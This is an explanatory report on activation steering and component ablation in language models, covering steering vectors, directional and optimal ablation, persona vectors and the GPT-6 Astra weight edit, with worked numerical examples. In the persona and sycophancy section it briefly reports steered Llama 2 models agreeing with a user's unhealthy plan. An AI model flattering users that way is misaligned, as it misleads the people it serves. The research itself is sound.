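# Activation Steering and Component Ablation in Large Language Models: How They Control Concepts and Where They Fail

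## How a language model computes, and where it can be edited

Activation steering and component ablation change what a large language model writes by editing the numbers inside it. A language model predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it, and to make each prediction it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Steering adds a chosen vector to those activations, for example to make a restaurant review more cheerful or to produce an answer in French. Ablation switches off or replaces one of the model's parts and lets the rest run as before. Both methods come from interpretability research, which tries to explain how trained networks produce their outputs, and researchers use them to test those explanations as well as to control models. What each method can do depends a good deal on how the model's computation is organized.

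### From one token to the next

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Sebastian Raschka finds that GPT-2 (2019) is surprisingly similar in structure to models from 2024 and 2025 such as DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4, so one description covers most of them.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each a number. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) gives the example of a tokenizer that turns "cat" into 1777. The model uses this number to look up a vector in a learned table called the embedding matrix. The vector has from a few hundred to tens of thousands of coordinates. Many models also encode the token's position in the text.

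This vector is the first state of the token's residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. If x is the stream before a block and F(x) is what the block computes from it, the stream afterwards is x + F(x). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) made this view of the transformer standard. It describes the stream as the sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added so far, which does no processing of its own but carries information between layers. In this report, an activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one token, usually a state of this stream.

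Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens, and it consists of several attention heads working side by side. At a given token, a head assigns a weight to that token and to each one before it, with the weights adding up to 1. It then passes the tokens' vectors through two learned matrices and adds the weighted total to the current token's stream:

output at token i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · W_O W_V xⱼ

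Here aᵢⱼ is the weight on token j. For example, when processing "sat", a head might put most of its weight on the earlier token "cat", and so carry information about the subject to the verb.

The other block is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on one token at a time. It typically has about four times as many neurons as the stream has coordinates. Each neuron takes the dot product of the stream with its input weights and applies a non-linear function to get a number n. It then adds n times a fixed output vector to the stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the input weights as a pattern detector and the output vector as what the pattern retrieves.

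Modern models normalize the input to each block. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 and many other models use, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. With either method, a block responds mostly to the stream's direction and hardly at all to its length, which matters for steering.

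After the last layer, the model normalizes the stream once more and takes its dot product with each token's output vector. The result is the token's logit, its score before conversion to a probability. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. The model picks a token from this distribution, perhaps "sleeps", appends it to the text and repeats the process.

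The final stream is a sum, so each logit is also a sum if the last normalization is treated as a fixed scaling. Ferrando and colleagues write it as the sum of one term from every attention head, one from every MLP block and one from the original embedding. A component therefore affects the output directly, through its own term, and indirectly, through what later components do with the vector it added. An edit has both effects too. Elhage and colleagues stress that whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, and they saw hints that some heads and neurons remove information by writing the negative of what they read.

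The same structure suggests editing directions in the residual stream rather than individual coordinates. Rotating the whole stream, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's outputs unchanged, so there is no particular reason to expect a single coordinate to have a meaning. Each neuron, however, has its own non-linear function, which breaks this symmetry and makes a single neuron more likely to have a meaning of its own. People also edit attention heads, whole layers, and sparse autoencoder features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct activations by combining a few directions at a time, and these directions are its features.

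### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis is the usual explanation for why adding a vector can make a text more cheerful. Under this hypothesis, a model represents each concept as a direction, a larger step along that direction means more of the concept, and concepts combine by adding their vectors. The idea is older than transformers. In early word vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" was close to "queen".

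Chris Olah set out the two parts of the hypothesis in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal research notes. *Intensity as scaling* means that a stronger presence of a concept is a longer vector in the same direction: mildly positive and ecstatic reviews differ in how far they lie along one line. *Composition as addition* means that when several concepts are present, the activation is the sum of their vectors. Together they give

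h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

where each v is a concept's direction and each a its strength. A cheerful French sentence about cooking would have sizeable amounts of three directions and little of most others. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) builds that last point into its statement of the hypothesis, in which only a small fraction of the directions are active at once and their total number far exceeds the number of coordinates. It follows that they cannot all be perpendicular, because a space with d coordinates has room for only d perpendicular directions. Moving along one will then register slightly on others.

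Olah's note also separates two ideas that earlier writing had conflated: that concepts scale and add, and that each concept takes up only one dimension. A concept could take up two dimensions and still scale and add.

In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis, that all the features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak form, that some are. The strong form has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which seem to lie on a circle. The weak form is nearly impossible to refute, since any feature that isn't linear can count as an exception. They propose replacing both with claims about one feature in one model, at one layer, on one dataset. They also ask researchers to specify whether they mean that a linear formula can recover the concept from the activation or that the model's later computation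 uses it. A concept can be recoverable from an activation even if the model's output doesn't depend on it, and editing the activation gives evidence about whether it does.

### The basic edits in two dimensions

Real activations have thousands of coordinates, but two are enough to show what the edits do. Let the activation be h = (3, 1), and suppose for simplicity that one component produced all of it. Let v = (0.6, 0.8) be a direction that we assume represents positive sentiment. Since v has length 1, the dot product h · v = 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6 measures how much of h lies along v.

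Steering replaces h with

h + αv

where α is the steering strength. With α = 2 the result is (4.2, 2.6), and the amount along v rises from 2.6 to 4.6. A negative α pushes the other way. The vector usually comes from comparing activations on examples with and without the concept.

Directional ablation removes the part of h that lies along v and keeps the remainder:

h − (h · v)v

In this example, the result is (3, 1) − 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.44, −1.08), whose dot product with v is zero. Unlike steering, this edit adapts to the input, because it subtracts whatever component the activation has along v.

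Component ablation replaces a component's whole output, regardless of v. The simplest replacement is zero, but an average or another uninformative value also works. Zeroing the component that produced h leaves (0, 0).

A two-word vocabulary can show how this affects the text. The word "great" has output vector (1, 1) and "awful" has (1, −1). We ignore normalization for now.

| Edit | Activation | Amount along v | Logit of "great" | Logit of "awful" | Probability of "great" |
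|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | 2.6 | 4 | 2 | 88% |
| Add 2v | (4.2, 2.6) | 4.6 | 6.8 | 1.6 | 99% |
| Remove the part along v | (1.44, −1.08) | 0 | 0.36 | 2.52 | 10% |
| Zero the component | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

Directional ablation and zeroing both leave nothing along v, but their outputs are very different. Removing the positive-sentiment direction left the rest of h, which in this toy model favors "awful", so the output was not neutral. Zeroing produced an even split, but it also deleted everything else the component had contributed, which in a real model could include grammar and subject matter.

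Normalization complicates steering at high strength. Adding 20v to the activations (3, 1) and (1, 3), which point in quite different directions, gives (15, 17) and (13, 19). After the next normalization these are much the same, so the later layers receive nearly the same input whatever the text was about. The strength at which this becomes a problem depends on the original length of the activations.

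Steering a real model also requires choosing a layer and a set of tokens. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tried every layer, then added their vectors at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat and layer 21 of Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, only at the last token position. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) describes steering at every generated token as common. The model computes its later layers from the changed activations, and attention heads at later tokens can also draw on them.

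### Editing the run or editing the weights

A few lines of code can make any of these edits while the model runs by intercepting an activation, changing it and passing it on. Directional ablation can also be made permanent because the residual stream is a sum. If no vector in the sum has a component along v, the total has none either.

So take each matrix W whose output goes into the stream, namely the output matrix of every attention head and of every MLP block, and replace it with

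W − v(vᵀW)

which subtracts from each column its part along v. Then do the same to the embedding vectors and to any bias vectors (constants that some models add). In the example, suppose a neuron with output vector (3, 1) wrote h by firing at strength 1. The edit changes its output vector to (1.44, −1.08). If the neuron fires at strength 2 on some other text it now writes (2.88, −2.16), and the product with v is still zero. No input can make it write along v again.

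The edited weights give exactly the same outputs as a run-time edit that removes v from the embedding and again after every block. They do not match a run-time edit at a single layer, because later components can still write along v. The equivalence also requires that block outputs be added to the residual stream unchanged. If a model first rescales each coordinate of those outputs, the weight edit must account for the rescaling too. Unlike a run-time edit, the weight edit cannot be switched off for a particular prompt.

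Some recent models no longer have a single residual stream. A 2024 design called hyper-connections replaces it with several parallel streams and learned mixing between them. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a DeepSeek paper, added a constraint on the mixing that keeps training stable. According to Raschka, DeepSeek's V4 models use this constrained version, with four streams for each token. In Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, learned weights instead let a layer draw directly on the outputs of earlier layers (Raschka, *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*).

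Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) warn in *Ablate and Rescue* that most interpretability methods assume one stream and do not carry over directly to models with several. They trained a four-stream model with 781 million parameters, zeroed two streams at a time, and then restored one of the pair. Restoring one stream undid between 58% and 84% of the change in the model's predictions, averaged over layers. If the damage from losing each stream simply added up, the two recovery figures for a pair would total 100%. They total well over 100% for every pair, which suggests that the streams hold a good deal of overlapping information and that zeroing only one understates what it carries.

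Directional ablation in the weights should still work in a model with parallel streams. Each new stream is a weighted sum of the old streams and a block's output, so if none of those has a part along v, the new stream doesn't either. To steer such a model, researchers must also choose which streams to add the vector to.

### Three positions and four standards

People who want to control a concept in a model's output disagree about where to intervene. Some steer the model's activations along a direction, because they want a method that is adjustable, takes little compute and leaves the weights unchanged. Others edit components, arguing that control should act on the heads, neurons or features that produce the behavior. A third group prefers to prompt the model or train it further, and doubts that internal edits add much to what prompting and training already do.

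To compare these options one has to say what a good edit is, and there are four standards to apply.

The most obvious measure is *effect*, meaning whether the output moves in the intended direction and by how much. Tan and colleagues use multiple-choice questions and subtract the logit of the answer that does not show the behavior from the logit of the answer that does. They measure this difference at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, fit a line, and use its slope as their score. In the toy example, the logit difference between "great" and "awful" rises from 2 to 5.2 as the strength goes from 0 to 2, a slope of 1.6.

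That score covers only two tokens, so it would look just as good if the model had begun to write nonsense. We therefore also need to measure *coherence*, which is whether the edited model's text is still fluent, on topic and free of repetition. Checking this requires whole passages of generated text.

*Specificity* is the degree to which an edit changes only its target. Braun gives an example from word vectors, where the gender direction overlaps with occupation directions, so moving "doctor" from male to female produces a vector near "nurse". An edit can have a strong effect and leave the model's output fluent while still changing more than its target.

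Finally, *transfer* is whether an edit built in one setting works in another task, format, language or model. Tan and colleagues build a vector under one prompt, apply it under a different one, and divide its score by the score of a vector built under the new prompt. A ratio of 1 means the two vectors score equally.

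## The case for steering by adding a direction

The case for steering begins with evidence that a model may have information its output doesn't use. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained simple classifiers on the activations of LLaMA 7B to tell true from false answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. The classifiers' accuracy was 40 points higher than that of the model's written answers. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a classifier that guesses is right half the time, while a model writing freely can go wrong in many ways. But if even part of the gap is real, adding a direction to the activations might bring the unused information into the model's answers.

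In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) make the more general argument that models may have abilities that prompts fail to elicit. In their thought experiment, a model has learned to imitate eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians, so it may contain the machinery for both eloquence and mathematics. But nobody in its training data wrote eloquent mathematics, so an accurate model of that data gives such text a low probability, and there may be no prompt that produces it. Adding a direction for eloquence while the model writes about mathematics could activate both. This is speculation that none of their experiments tests, but it illustrates what proponents mean when they say that steering acts on what a model represents rather than on what someone tells it.

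Steering also takes little time and compute. Turner and colleagues get a vector from two short prompts without any training, and they found most of their example pairs within minutes. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, use hundreds of examples and still need less than five minutes on one GPU. The strength of steering can be adjusted continuously, unlike the presence of a word in a prompt. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so one copy of a model can serve users who want different vectors or none. Braun points out that steering can also be combined with prompting.

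Proponents also like that they can switch steering off, but its effect can persist. To save time, a model caches the information its attention heads will need from earlier tokens. If those tokens were steered, the cache still reflects the steering after it stops, so removing the effect completely requires recomputing the cache. *Improving Activation Steering*, a page about a 2026 paper, says this cache causes a loss of coherence that builds up over the turns of a conversation.

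Turner and colleagues concede that fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) is more flexible, and they doubt that steering can teach a model a new skill. Steering also requires access to the model's activations, which companies that offer models over the internet generally don't provide.

### From one pair of prompts to hundreds

To make a vector for affection, Turner and colleagues take the prompts "Love" and "Hate". They pad the shorter prompt with spaces until both have the same number of tokens, run the model on each, and record the activations entering a chosen layer. Subtracting the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations gives a vector for each token position. They multiply these vectors by the steering strength and add them to the activations of the user's prompt at the same layer, starting from its first token. In one example, the steered model continued the prompt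 "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

Choosing the pair takes some trial and error. "Love" minus a blank prompt did not work, and the model went on insulting the reader, but "Weddings" minus a blank prompt worked well. Another pair was meant to install a rule that the model should follow the word "goose" with a scream, but it produced gibberish.

Turner and colleagues tested whether a steering vector works only like a hidden word, as if someone had typed "Anger" into the prompt. They added a vector for anger minus calm at layer 20 of GPT-2 XL. When they built the vector from the two words' embeddings alone, before any layer had processed them, the completions were hardly angrier than usual. The effect was noticeable but unsteady with activations from just before layer 2, and stronger still with activations from layer 20. Most of the effect therefore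 depends on what the layers compute from the words.

A single pair also carries accidents, since "Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment. Panickssery and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging over many pairs, in a method they call contrastive activation addition. Each pair consists of one multiple-choice question with two different answers appended. For a preference for immediate rewards, the question might offer a small cake now or a larger one later, with "A" appended in one copy and "B" in the other. The vector is the average difference between the activations at the answer letter:

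v = (1/N) Σ [a(question, answer with the behavior) − a(question, answer without it)]

where a(…) is the activation at the chosen layer and N is the number of pairs. The question is the same in both copies, so whatever depends only on the question cancels. The difference between the letters "A" and "B" cancels too, provided each letter stands for the behavior about equally often.

Here is the calculation for four activations with two coordinates each. Suppose they come from cheerful and flat reviews of the same two restaurants.

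| Restaurant | Cheerful review | Flat review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (5, 4) | (2, 1) | (3, 3) |
| Second | (3, 6) | (0, 1) | (3, 5) |
| Mean | (4, 5) | (1, 1) | (3, 4) |

The difference in means is (4, 5) − (1, 1) = (3, 4), which is also the mean of the two differences. Either restaurant alone would have given a somewhat different direction. The vector (3, 4) has length 5, and dividing it by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8), the sentiment direction we assumed in the earlier toy example.

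The cheerful reviews measure 6.2 and 6.6 along this direction, and the flat ones measure 2.0 and 0.8. Their averages, 6.4 and 1.4, are 5 apart, which is the length of the full difference (3, 4). Adding that difference once therefore moves an average flat activation to the position of an average cheerful one, so a strength of 1 has a natural meaning when the difference in means has not been rescaled. Adding it to the first flat review gives (5, 5), close to its cheerful counterpart at (5, 4).

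### Other ways to find a direction

Li and colleagues take their directions from individual attention heads rather than the residual stream, on the theory that editing fewer places disturbs the model less. From TruthfulQA they made 5,918 question-answer pairs, each labeled true or false, and recorded every head's activation at the last token. For each head they trained a linear classifier, or probe, on four fifths of the pairs and tested it on the rest. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best, for a head in layer 14, was right 83.3% of the time.

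They then keep the K heads with the most accurate probes and leave the others alone. Each selected head needs a direction θ, which can be the probe's weights or the difference in means between true and false answers. The last ingredient is σ, the standard deviation of the head's activations along θ. If z is what the head has gathered from the earlier tokens and W_O is its output matrix, the head now writes

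W_O (z + ασθ)

to the residual stream instead of W_O z. In the restaurant example, the four activations measure 6.2, 6.6, 2.0 and 0.8 along the direction, so σ is about 2.5, and α = 2 would produce a shift of about 5. Measuring strength in standard deviations lets one value of α suit heads whose activations differ in size.

Multiplying out the formula shows that each selected head adds a vector, ασW_Oθ, that does not depend on the input. The method is therefore equivalent to adding a fixed vector to the residual stream at every layer that has a selected head. Selecting heads changes the composition of that vector by leaving out directions from heads that carry little information about truth.

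In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) named a broader program inspired by cognitive neuroscience. It looks for patterns across the whole population of neurons that correspond to high-level concepts such as honesty, instead of explaining the network one part at a time. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, divides the work into two steps, reading and control. In reading, researchers give the model contrasting inputs and extract a representation of the concept from the differences in its activations. In control, they use that representation to modify the activations. Reading methods include the difference in means and principal component analysis, which finds the line along which a set of vectors varies most. Panickssery and colleagues cite earlier work in which the two methods gave similar vectors. Researchers can also use a direction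 from the reading step to measure a concept without steering the model.

With all these methods, researchers compute a vector from recorded activations and only then test its effect on the text. They can instead search for a vector that produces the desired effect. They freeze the model's weights, add an initial vector at a chosen layer, and measure how improbable the desired text is. Gradient descent then calculates how a small change in each coordinate of the vector would affect that number, adjusts the vector to lower it, and repeats. This trains a few thousand numbers rather than billions. The approach predates the methods above. Turner and colleagues cite 2022 work by Nishant Subramani and colleagues, who found vectors that made a frozen model reproduce particular sentences almost perfectly. Its drawback was that each vector required a new optimization.

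*LinEAS* (2025) gives another reason to train. Fitting a map at one layer ignores how later layers will process the changed activations, so it can cause unintended shifts on new inputs. *LinEAS* fits the edits at all layers together, with a loss that compares the resulting activations with those of the target examples at every layer. It needs only a handful of examples, which don't have to be paired. An optional penalty drives most of the edits to zero, so training also selects which neurons to change.

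People who prefer to edit components often use a sparse autoencoder feature as their direction. This requires a trained autoencoder but no contrasting examples.

### Layer, tokens and strength

Steering with a vector requires choosing the layer at which to add it and the strength. The usual way to choose the layer is to try them all. Panickssery and colleagues tested each layer of Llama 2 7B Chat with strengths of −1 and 1, measured the effect on 50 held-out questions, and found the largest effects around layer 13. In the 13-billion-parameter version, the best layer was usually 14 or 15. The weddings vector in GPT-2 XL already had an effect at the first layer, and the effect peaked at layer 6 and then declined.

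Such peaks may occur because early layers have not yet computed the concept and late layers have already used it. Panickssery and colleagues found signs of both. When they plotted the activations, examples with and without a behavior began to form separate groups about a third of the way through the model, often suddenly from one layer to the next. When they added the vector from layer 13 at other layers, it worked even better at some earlier layers, but its effect fell steeply around layer 17. So the best layer to take a vector from may not be the best layer to add it to.

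The methods differ more in which tokens they steer. Turner and colleagues change only the first few positions of the prompt and rely on attention heads to carry the effect forward. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every position after the user's prompt, and Li and colleagues repeat their edit for each new token. Steering at every position makes the effect last longer, but the disturbance accumulates. Panickssery and colleagues suggest that steering fewer, better-chosen tokens would allow a larger push before the quality of the text drops.

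The strength has to be tuned by experiment. Turner and colleagues typically searched between 3 and 20 and rarely needed more than 15. At 100, their weddings vector produced broken sentences that still mentioned weddings. Panickssery and colleagues first chose the layer using one fixed strength, then tried several strengths at that layer, narrowing the range when larger values made the writing worse. They acknowledge that this order can bias the choice of layer. The norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so the same strength may be too small at one layer and about right at another. Searching over layer and strength together avoids this problem but takes many more runs.

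The best steering strength, α, depends on what the user wants. Li and colleagues found that a stronger push toward truthfulness makes answers less helpful, because a model that says "I have no comment" never says anything false. They therefore score the model by multiplying the share of true answers by the share of informative ones. They also check how much the edit changes the model's predictions on ordinary web text. They advise users to raise α if avoiding false answers matters most to them, and to lower it if they also want helpful answers.

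Steering at a fixed strength also pushes just as hard on inputs that need no correction. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) separates when to steer from how to steer. Its method calculates a scaling factor for each layer and input, which is large only when the method detects the undesired behavior. This factor can multiply the output of any existing steering method.

### What the founding experiments measured

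The first experiments used models that are now small and old, but they showed that the method has real effects. In GPT-2 XL, adding the weddings vector at the best layer put wedding-related words into more than 90% of completions, compared with about 2% without it. The vector also lowered perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, by 12.5% on sentences from wedding-related documents and by 0.6% on sentences from other documents. It therefore made one topic more likely with almost no harm to the model's predictions of other text. Putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence did not achieve this.

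For sentiment, Turner and colleagues asked models to continue film reviews with the opposite sentiment. Another model rated the sentiment of the continuations, and a third measured disfluency by scoring how improbable the text was. The versions of OPT and LLaMA-3 used here have 6.7 billion and 8 billion parameters, respectively.

| Model and change | Sentiment changed, unsteered | Sentiment changed, steered | Disfluency, unsteered | Disfluency, steered |
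|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, negative to positive | 44.5% | 56.4% | 9.4 | 21.0 |
| OPT, positive to negative | 17.5% | 43.2% | 9.0 | 24.2 |
| LLaMA-3, negative to positive | 41.7% | 66.9% | 6.1 | 15.2 |
| LLaMA-3, positive to negative | 13.8% | 26.8% | 5.8 | 8.6 |

Steering helped in all four cases, by 12 to 26 percentage points. It also made the text 1.5 to 2.7 times as improbable under the judging model. Some of this increase may be harmless, since a positive second half is unlikely in a harsh review, however well written. The effect is clear, but 27% is too low for a user who wants reliable control.

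Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviors and scored the probability that the model gave to the answer showing the behavior. In Llama 2 13B Chat, the score for preferring immediate rewards was 0.49 without steering, 0.66 with the vector added and 0.44 with it subtracted. For sycophancy, meaning agreement with whatever the user believes, the score was 0.63 without steering and 0.56 with the vector subtracted, but adding the vector also lowered it slightly, to 0.60. The vectors also affected open-ended answers. When a user proposed eating only dessert at every meal, Llama 2 7B Chat called it a great idea with the sycophancy vector added and recommended a balanced diet with the vector subtracted.

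They also tested general knowledge with MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, after reducing each question to two options. The average probability of the correct answer was 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it. They concluded that steering did no significant harm, but guessing would score 0.50, so a drop from 0.63 to 0.57 removes nearly half of the model's advantage over chance. That drop occurred when they subtracted the vector for hallucination to make the model more factual.

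The largest early gain was in truthfulness. Li and colleagues raised the score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1% on TruthfulQA. They report needing as few as 40 examples to find the heads and directions. Two fine-tuned GPT-3 models graded the answers, and a blind human check found that they slightly overestimated truthfulness and underestimated informativeness. The directions came from the same benchmark as the test questions, and the improvement was smaller on three other benchmarks.

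All these figures are averages, and an average can conceal inputs on which a vector does nothing or has the opposite effect.

### Persona vectors

In the early methods, people had to write the contrasting examples. Anthropic's persona vectors, from 2025, automate this step for character traits. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a user describes a trait in ordinary language, and an automatic procedure produces the contrasting examples from that description. The persona vector is the difference between the mean activations for examples that show the trait and those that don't.

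Subtracting the vector to suppress a trait is useful after fine-tuning, which can change a model's character in unintended ways. The vector can also be used for monitoring, because its dot product with an activation measures how far the model has moved toward the trait. This may reveal the shift before a reader would notice it in the text.

Later work extended the method to the Big Five, the standard personality dimensions in psychology, which include extraversion and agreeableness. The researchers extracted ten vectors, one for each end of each dimension, and combined them to control several traits at once. Extracting both ends allows for the possibility that a dimension isn't exactly one line in activation space, in which case the vector for introversion wouldn't just be the vector for extraversion with its sign reversed.

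### GPT-6 Astra and the looping model

One striking recent result did not look like steering at first. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make a small reasoning model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at mathematics without training it. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights. Accuracy on the mathematics problems in MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, roughly tripled. The MIT group called this native weight editing. In *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, Honnibal (2026) objected that Astra had done this part of the work by writing Python programs, not by reading the raw numbers.

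In *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, Barry (2026) used the released logs to reconstruct what Astra did about Qwen's repetition. On MATH-500, 93% of the original model's answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens without a result because the model kept repeating the same few lines. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a piece of productive reasoning and a version of it that goes in circles. It ran all eight through Qwen, averaged the residual stream over each group at one layer, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the result to length 1. This difference in means, from only four pairs, gave a direction u for looping.

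Astra then edited neurons in the MLP blocks of layers 15 and 19, replacing each one's output vector w with

w − α(u · w)u

With α = 1, this removes the part of w along u, as the weight edit for directional ablation does, but only in two blocks. Astra found that larger values worked better. The original model solved about 9% of practice problems. Editing every neuron in the two blocks raised this to 33% with α = 1, 43% with α = 2 and 48% with α = 3. Replacing u with a random direction gave 12.5%, so the gain depended on the direction. The final version, which solved 55%, used α = 6 and edited only the 64 neurons in each layer that wrote most strongly along u in looping text.

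With α above 1, a neuron that used to push toward looping pushes away from it. Take the neuron with output vector (3, 1) again, and let u be (0.6, 0.8). When it fires at strength 1, it originally writes 2.6 along u. After an edit with α = 6 it writes 2.6 − 6 × 2.6 = −13, and at firing strength 0.1 it writes only −1.3. Summed over all the edited neurons, the change to the residual stream at each token is

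−α [Σⱼ nⱼ (u · wⱼ)] u

where nⱼ is how strongly neuron j fires. This is a fixed direction multiplied by a number that depends on the current activation. The chosen neurons wrote the most along u in loops, so the push should be strong there and weaker when the reasoning is going well.

Wang, Hsu and colleagues made this argument explicitly in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* on 17 November 2026. They showed that the edit is a special case of activation steering with a context-dependent strength, and that Astra had followed a standard recipe from the steering literature. They improved on it by keeping the direction fixed and training a "sensing vector" that determines how strongly to steer at each token. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* had proposed the same separation of when to steer from how to steer a year earlier.

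Barry replaced Astra's search with a standard optimization. According to the logs, Astra took 15 minutes to find u and about 8 hours to decide which neurons to edit and by how much. Barry labeled tokens from Qwen's output as looping or productive, then used the optimization to find the smallest edit that would push looping tokens away from u while leaving productive ones nearly unchanged. The optimization took a couple of runs of about a minute each. In the table, GSM8K is a set of school math problems, and all scores are percentages.

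| Version of Qwen3.5-0.8B | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.0 | 14.1 | 22.9 | 0 |
| Astra's edit | 50.9 | 68.2 | 61.9 | 130,188 |
| Barry's edit, Astra's direction | 51.7 | 69.6 | 59.7 | 16,291 |
| Barry's edit, direction from Qwen's own output | 47.8 | 65.4 | 60.4 | 16,271 |

One eighth of the changes achieved the same result. Wang and colleagues found Astra's short invented texts substantially more effective than Qwen's real output as a source for the direction. In Barry's test, shown in the last row, the invented texts had only a small advantage on mathematics and none on IFEval. Choosing the strengths carefully may make up for a less accurate direction, but neither comparison was designed to settle this.

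This is a strong result for advocates of steering, because a direction from eight short texts greatly improved a 2026 model's performance on three benchmarks. It also fits Turner and colleagues' expectation that steering brings out existing abilities rather than creating new ones. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, points to the MIT group's control experiment with Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops. Astra raised that model's accuracy only from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. Evidently, Qwen could already do the mathematics when it didn't get stuck.

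Maier also lists reasons for caution. Astra had one attempt at each test-run budget, and more runs did not always help. With 25 runs, it reached only 14.1% on MATH-500 and scored lower on IFEval than with 10. The MIT group also did not compare the edit with simpler remedies for loops, such as changing how the model picks its next token. An audit reported in Radar Digital's *GPT-6 Astra fixes Qwen flaw without retraining at MIT* (2026) found that changes to Qwen's configuration also recover much of the lost performance.

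## The case for editing components

Astra's repair of Qwen also supports the case for editing components. Astra found its direction by comparing texts, as steering researchers do, but then changed a small number of specific neurons.

The residual stream is the sum of the outputs of the embedding, attention heads and neurons, so if it has a large value along a direction for cheerfulness, at least one of them put it there. A difference in means shows that cheerful and flat texts produce different activations, but not which parts are responsible. Someone who finds those parts can turn them down or up instead of adding a vector to the total. Turning down a neuron changes nothing on texts where it doesn't fire, and elsewhere the change grows with how strongly it fires. A steering vector of fixed strength adds the same amount whatever the text.

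Editing a component also tests an explanation of how the model works. If a component represents China, removing it should ruin answers about China without affecting answers about Peru. Replacing it with the component for Nigeria should make the model answer questions about China as if they were about Nigeria.

Editing components works only if a model has parts that carry recognizable concepts and researchers can switch a part off without otherwise changing the model. This second condition is harder to meet than it sounds.

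### What to put in a component's place

Later layers need some value from every component, so ablating a component means choosing a value to replace its output. Let A(x) be the component's output on input x, and let X′ be another input drawn at random from the same task.

| Method | Replacement for A(x) |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 |
| Mean ablation | E[A(X′)], the average output over the task's inputs |
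| Resample ablation | A(X′), the output on one random input |
| Optimal ablation | a*, the constant that disturbs the model's predictions least |

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, introduced the last of these. Their definition is

a* = argminₐ E[L(M_A(X, a), M(X))]

where M(X) is the full model's prediction, M_A(X, a) is its prediction when the component outputs a, and L measures how far apart the two are. No formula gives a* directly, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. The component's importance is the amount by which ablating it raises the average of L.

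Setting a component's output to zero can give the later layers of a real model an input unlike those they were trained on. If the component's outputs always lie between 3 and 11, for example, 5 is an ordinary value but 0 is outside the range. Zero was neutral in the earlier two-dimensional example, where it left an even split between "great" and "awful", only because the component had produced the whole stream.

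Li and Janson distinguish two ways that replacing a component's output does damage. *Deletion* removes information about the input that later layers would have used. *Spoofing* inserts false information, so the model either treats the input as a different one or receives a combination of signals that never occurred in training. A measure of a component's importance should count only the damage from deletion.

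To see how much the choice matters, suppose a component outputs 3, 5, 5 and 11 on four equally common inputs, and the rest of the model passes this number on unchanged. Let L be the distance between the new output and the old one.

| Replacement | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Zero | 6 |
| One of the four outputs at random | 3 |
| The mean, 6 | 2.5 |
| The optimal constant, 5 | 2 |

The ablation in every row discards all the information the component had about the input, so the differences between rows must come from spoofing. Setting the component to zero makes it look three times as important as setting it to the optimal constant does.

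Li and Janson prove that optimal ablation always gives the lowest measured importance among methods whose replacement doesn't depend on the input. By definition, a* is the constant with the lowest average loss. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its loss is an average of their losses, which can't be lower than the smallest of them. In the example, the four outputs used as constants have losses of 3, 2, 2 and 5, which average to the 3 in the table. Any damage beyond that of a* is therefore spoofing. Replacing the component with a* may still cause some spoofing, since every value a component can take may carry some information to the later layers.

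GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". On this task, for the median attention head or MLP block, importance under optimal ablation was 33.0% of that under mean ablation, 17.7% of that under resample ablation and 11.1% of that under zero ablation. So for a typical component, nearly nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation came from using zero as the replacement value.

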